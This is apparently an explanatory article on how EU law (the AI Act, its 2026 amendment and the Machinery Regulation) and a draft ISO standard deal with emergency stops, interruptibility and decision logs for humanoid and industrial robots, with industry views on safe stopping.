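The European Parliament asked for stops and records long before these rules, in a resolution on civil law rules for robotics adopted on 16 February 2017. An annex asked designers to include obvious opt-out mechanisms ("kill switches") and to make it possible to reconstruct a robot's decisions. The resolution also called for advanced robots to carry a "black box" that records the logic behind their decisions. It was not binding and didn't specify which parts of a robot a kill switch should turn off.

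The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the AI Act, requires AI systems that it classifies as high-risk to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers must keep the logs that they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to intervene or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure, so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". The text is an online version of the law as amended in July 2026. The requirement applies "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article doesn't define a safe state.

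The Machinery Regulation concerns dangerous motion, while Article 14 of the AI Act concerns the AI system itself. Cutting a robot's motor power doesn't stop a language model from directing other machines, so a person would also need a way to stop the model's commands. This wouldn't necessarily mean switching off the computer, because a paused program can remain in memory for inspection.

### Machinery gets its own AI rules by August 2028

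Article 14 of the AI Act will not apply directly to most industrial robots. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to the part of the Act where only a few articles apply. Lawmakers wanted to avoid making manufacturers follow two overlapping sets of requirements.

The European Commission must now add requirements to the Machinery Regulation for AI that is high-risk because it is a safety component in a machine or is the machine itself. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on human oversight and logs, and must apply by 2 August 2028.

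| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its rules on stops and records |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's main requirements for high-risk uses listed in its Annex III, such as certain biometric systems |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's requirements for other high-risk products, and the matching rules for machinery |

For about a year and a half, industrial robots will have to meet the machinery rules on stopping, but the law won't specifically require their AI to be interruptible. A robot that identifies people by their faces could come under the AI Act earlier.

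EUROGIP (2026), a French organisation that follows European workplace safety, notes that the effect of the change depends on what the Commission writes. For logs, the Commission could keep the one-year rule for safety decisions and require a log of everything else the AI does, kept for at least six months. Or it could adapt the requirements more narrowly to machines. The first option would help accident investigators much more, because an accident may begin with a planning decision made outside any safety system.

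Until standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act. Those may help with logs and human oversight, but a general AI standard is unlikely to cover how a walking robot should stop.

### A draft standard for robots that need power to balance

According to ISO, ISO/CD 25785-1 covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They may have any number of legs or balance on wheels. The definition implies that cutting the power can be a hazard.

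In June 2026, the draft was at stage 30.20, in which the responsible committee reviews and comments on it. A wider vote usually follows before publication, so the requirements may still change. A humanoid maker that must comply with the Machinery Regulation in January 2027 is unlikely to have the finished standard by then.

The draft also doesn't cover all humanoids. It excludes robots in homes and other places open to the public, robots that people wear, and robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control. A G1 that walks by itself between two workstations could be covered, but not one steered by remote control. The draft also leaves out hazards from loads such as molten metal, so it wouldn't settle how a humanoid pouring molten metal should stop safely.

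Part 1 covers the robot, and a planned second part will cover its use in a particular workplace. The distance between a light curtain and a humanoid seems to belong in the second part, but it depends on how long the robot takes to stop, so the two parts will have to be consistent. The Siemens team's work on certification suggests that the walking controller, whose failure rate nobody knows, will be the hardest part of the robot to write a requirement for.

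At a trade show in May 2025, Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of Agility Robotics, said that the industry lacked even "that easy big red button e-stop capability" (Tech Briefs, 2025). Some humanoids already had stop buttons, so she probably meant that pressing one did not reliably bring a humanoid to a safe stop. She named safety responses and payload control among seven problems that makers had to solve before humanoids could leave their work cells. In the published account, she did not propose an alternative to cutting power.

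Wise also explained that humanoid makers can't simply copy the rules for wheeled warehouse robots, because those robots stay safe mainly by keeping their distance and stopping when someone comes too close. A humanoid has to touch things to be useful, and it has to balance while doing so. If it stops while carrying a box, it must deal with both its own weight and the box's.

Tech Briefs lists three leaders of the American delegation working on the standard: Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics, Kevin Reese of Agility Robotics, who is the project leader, and Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, a trade group. The makers know best how their robots fall, but they also have a commercial interest in a standard that their existing designs can meet. Spot's sit-then-cut sequence and Digit's staged stop would fit a rule that allowed a short controlled movement before the power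 goes off. A rule that allowed robots to remain standing under power would suit the Siemens design better.

China's first national standards for humanoids, due to take effect in April 2027, set numerical requirements for balance software and walking speed. A maker could meet those requirements without deciding what its emergency stop should disconnect.
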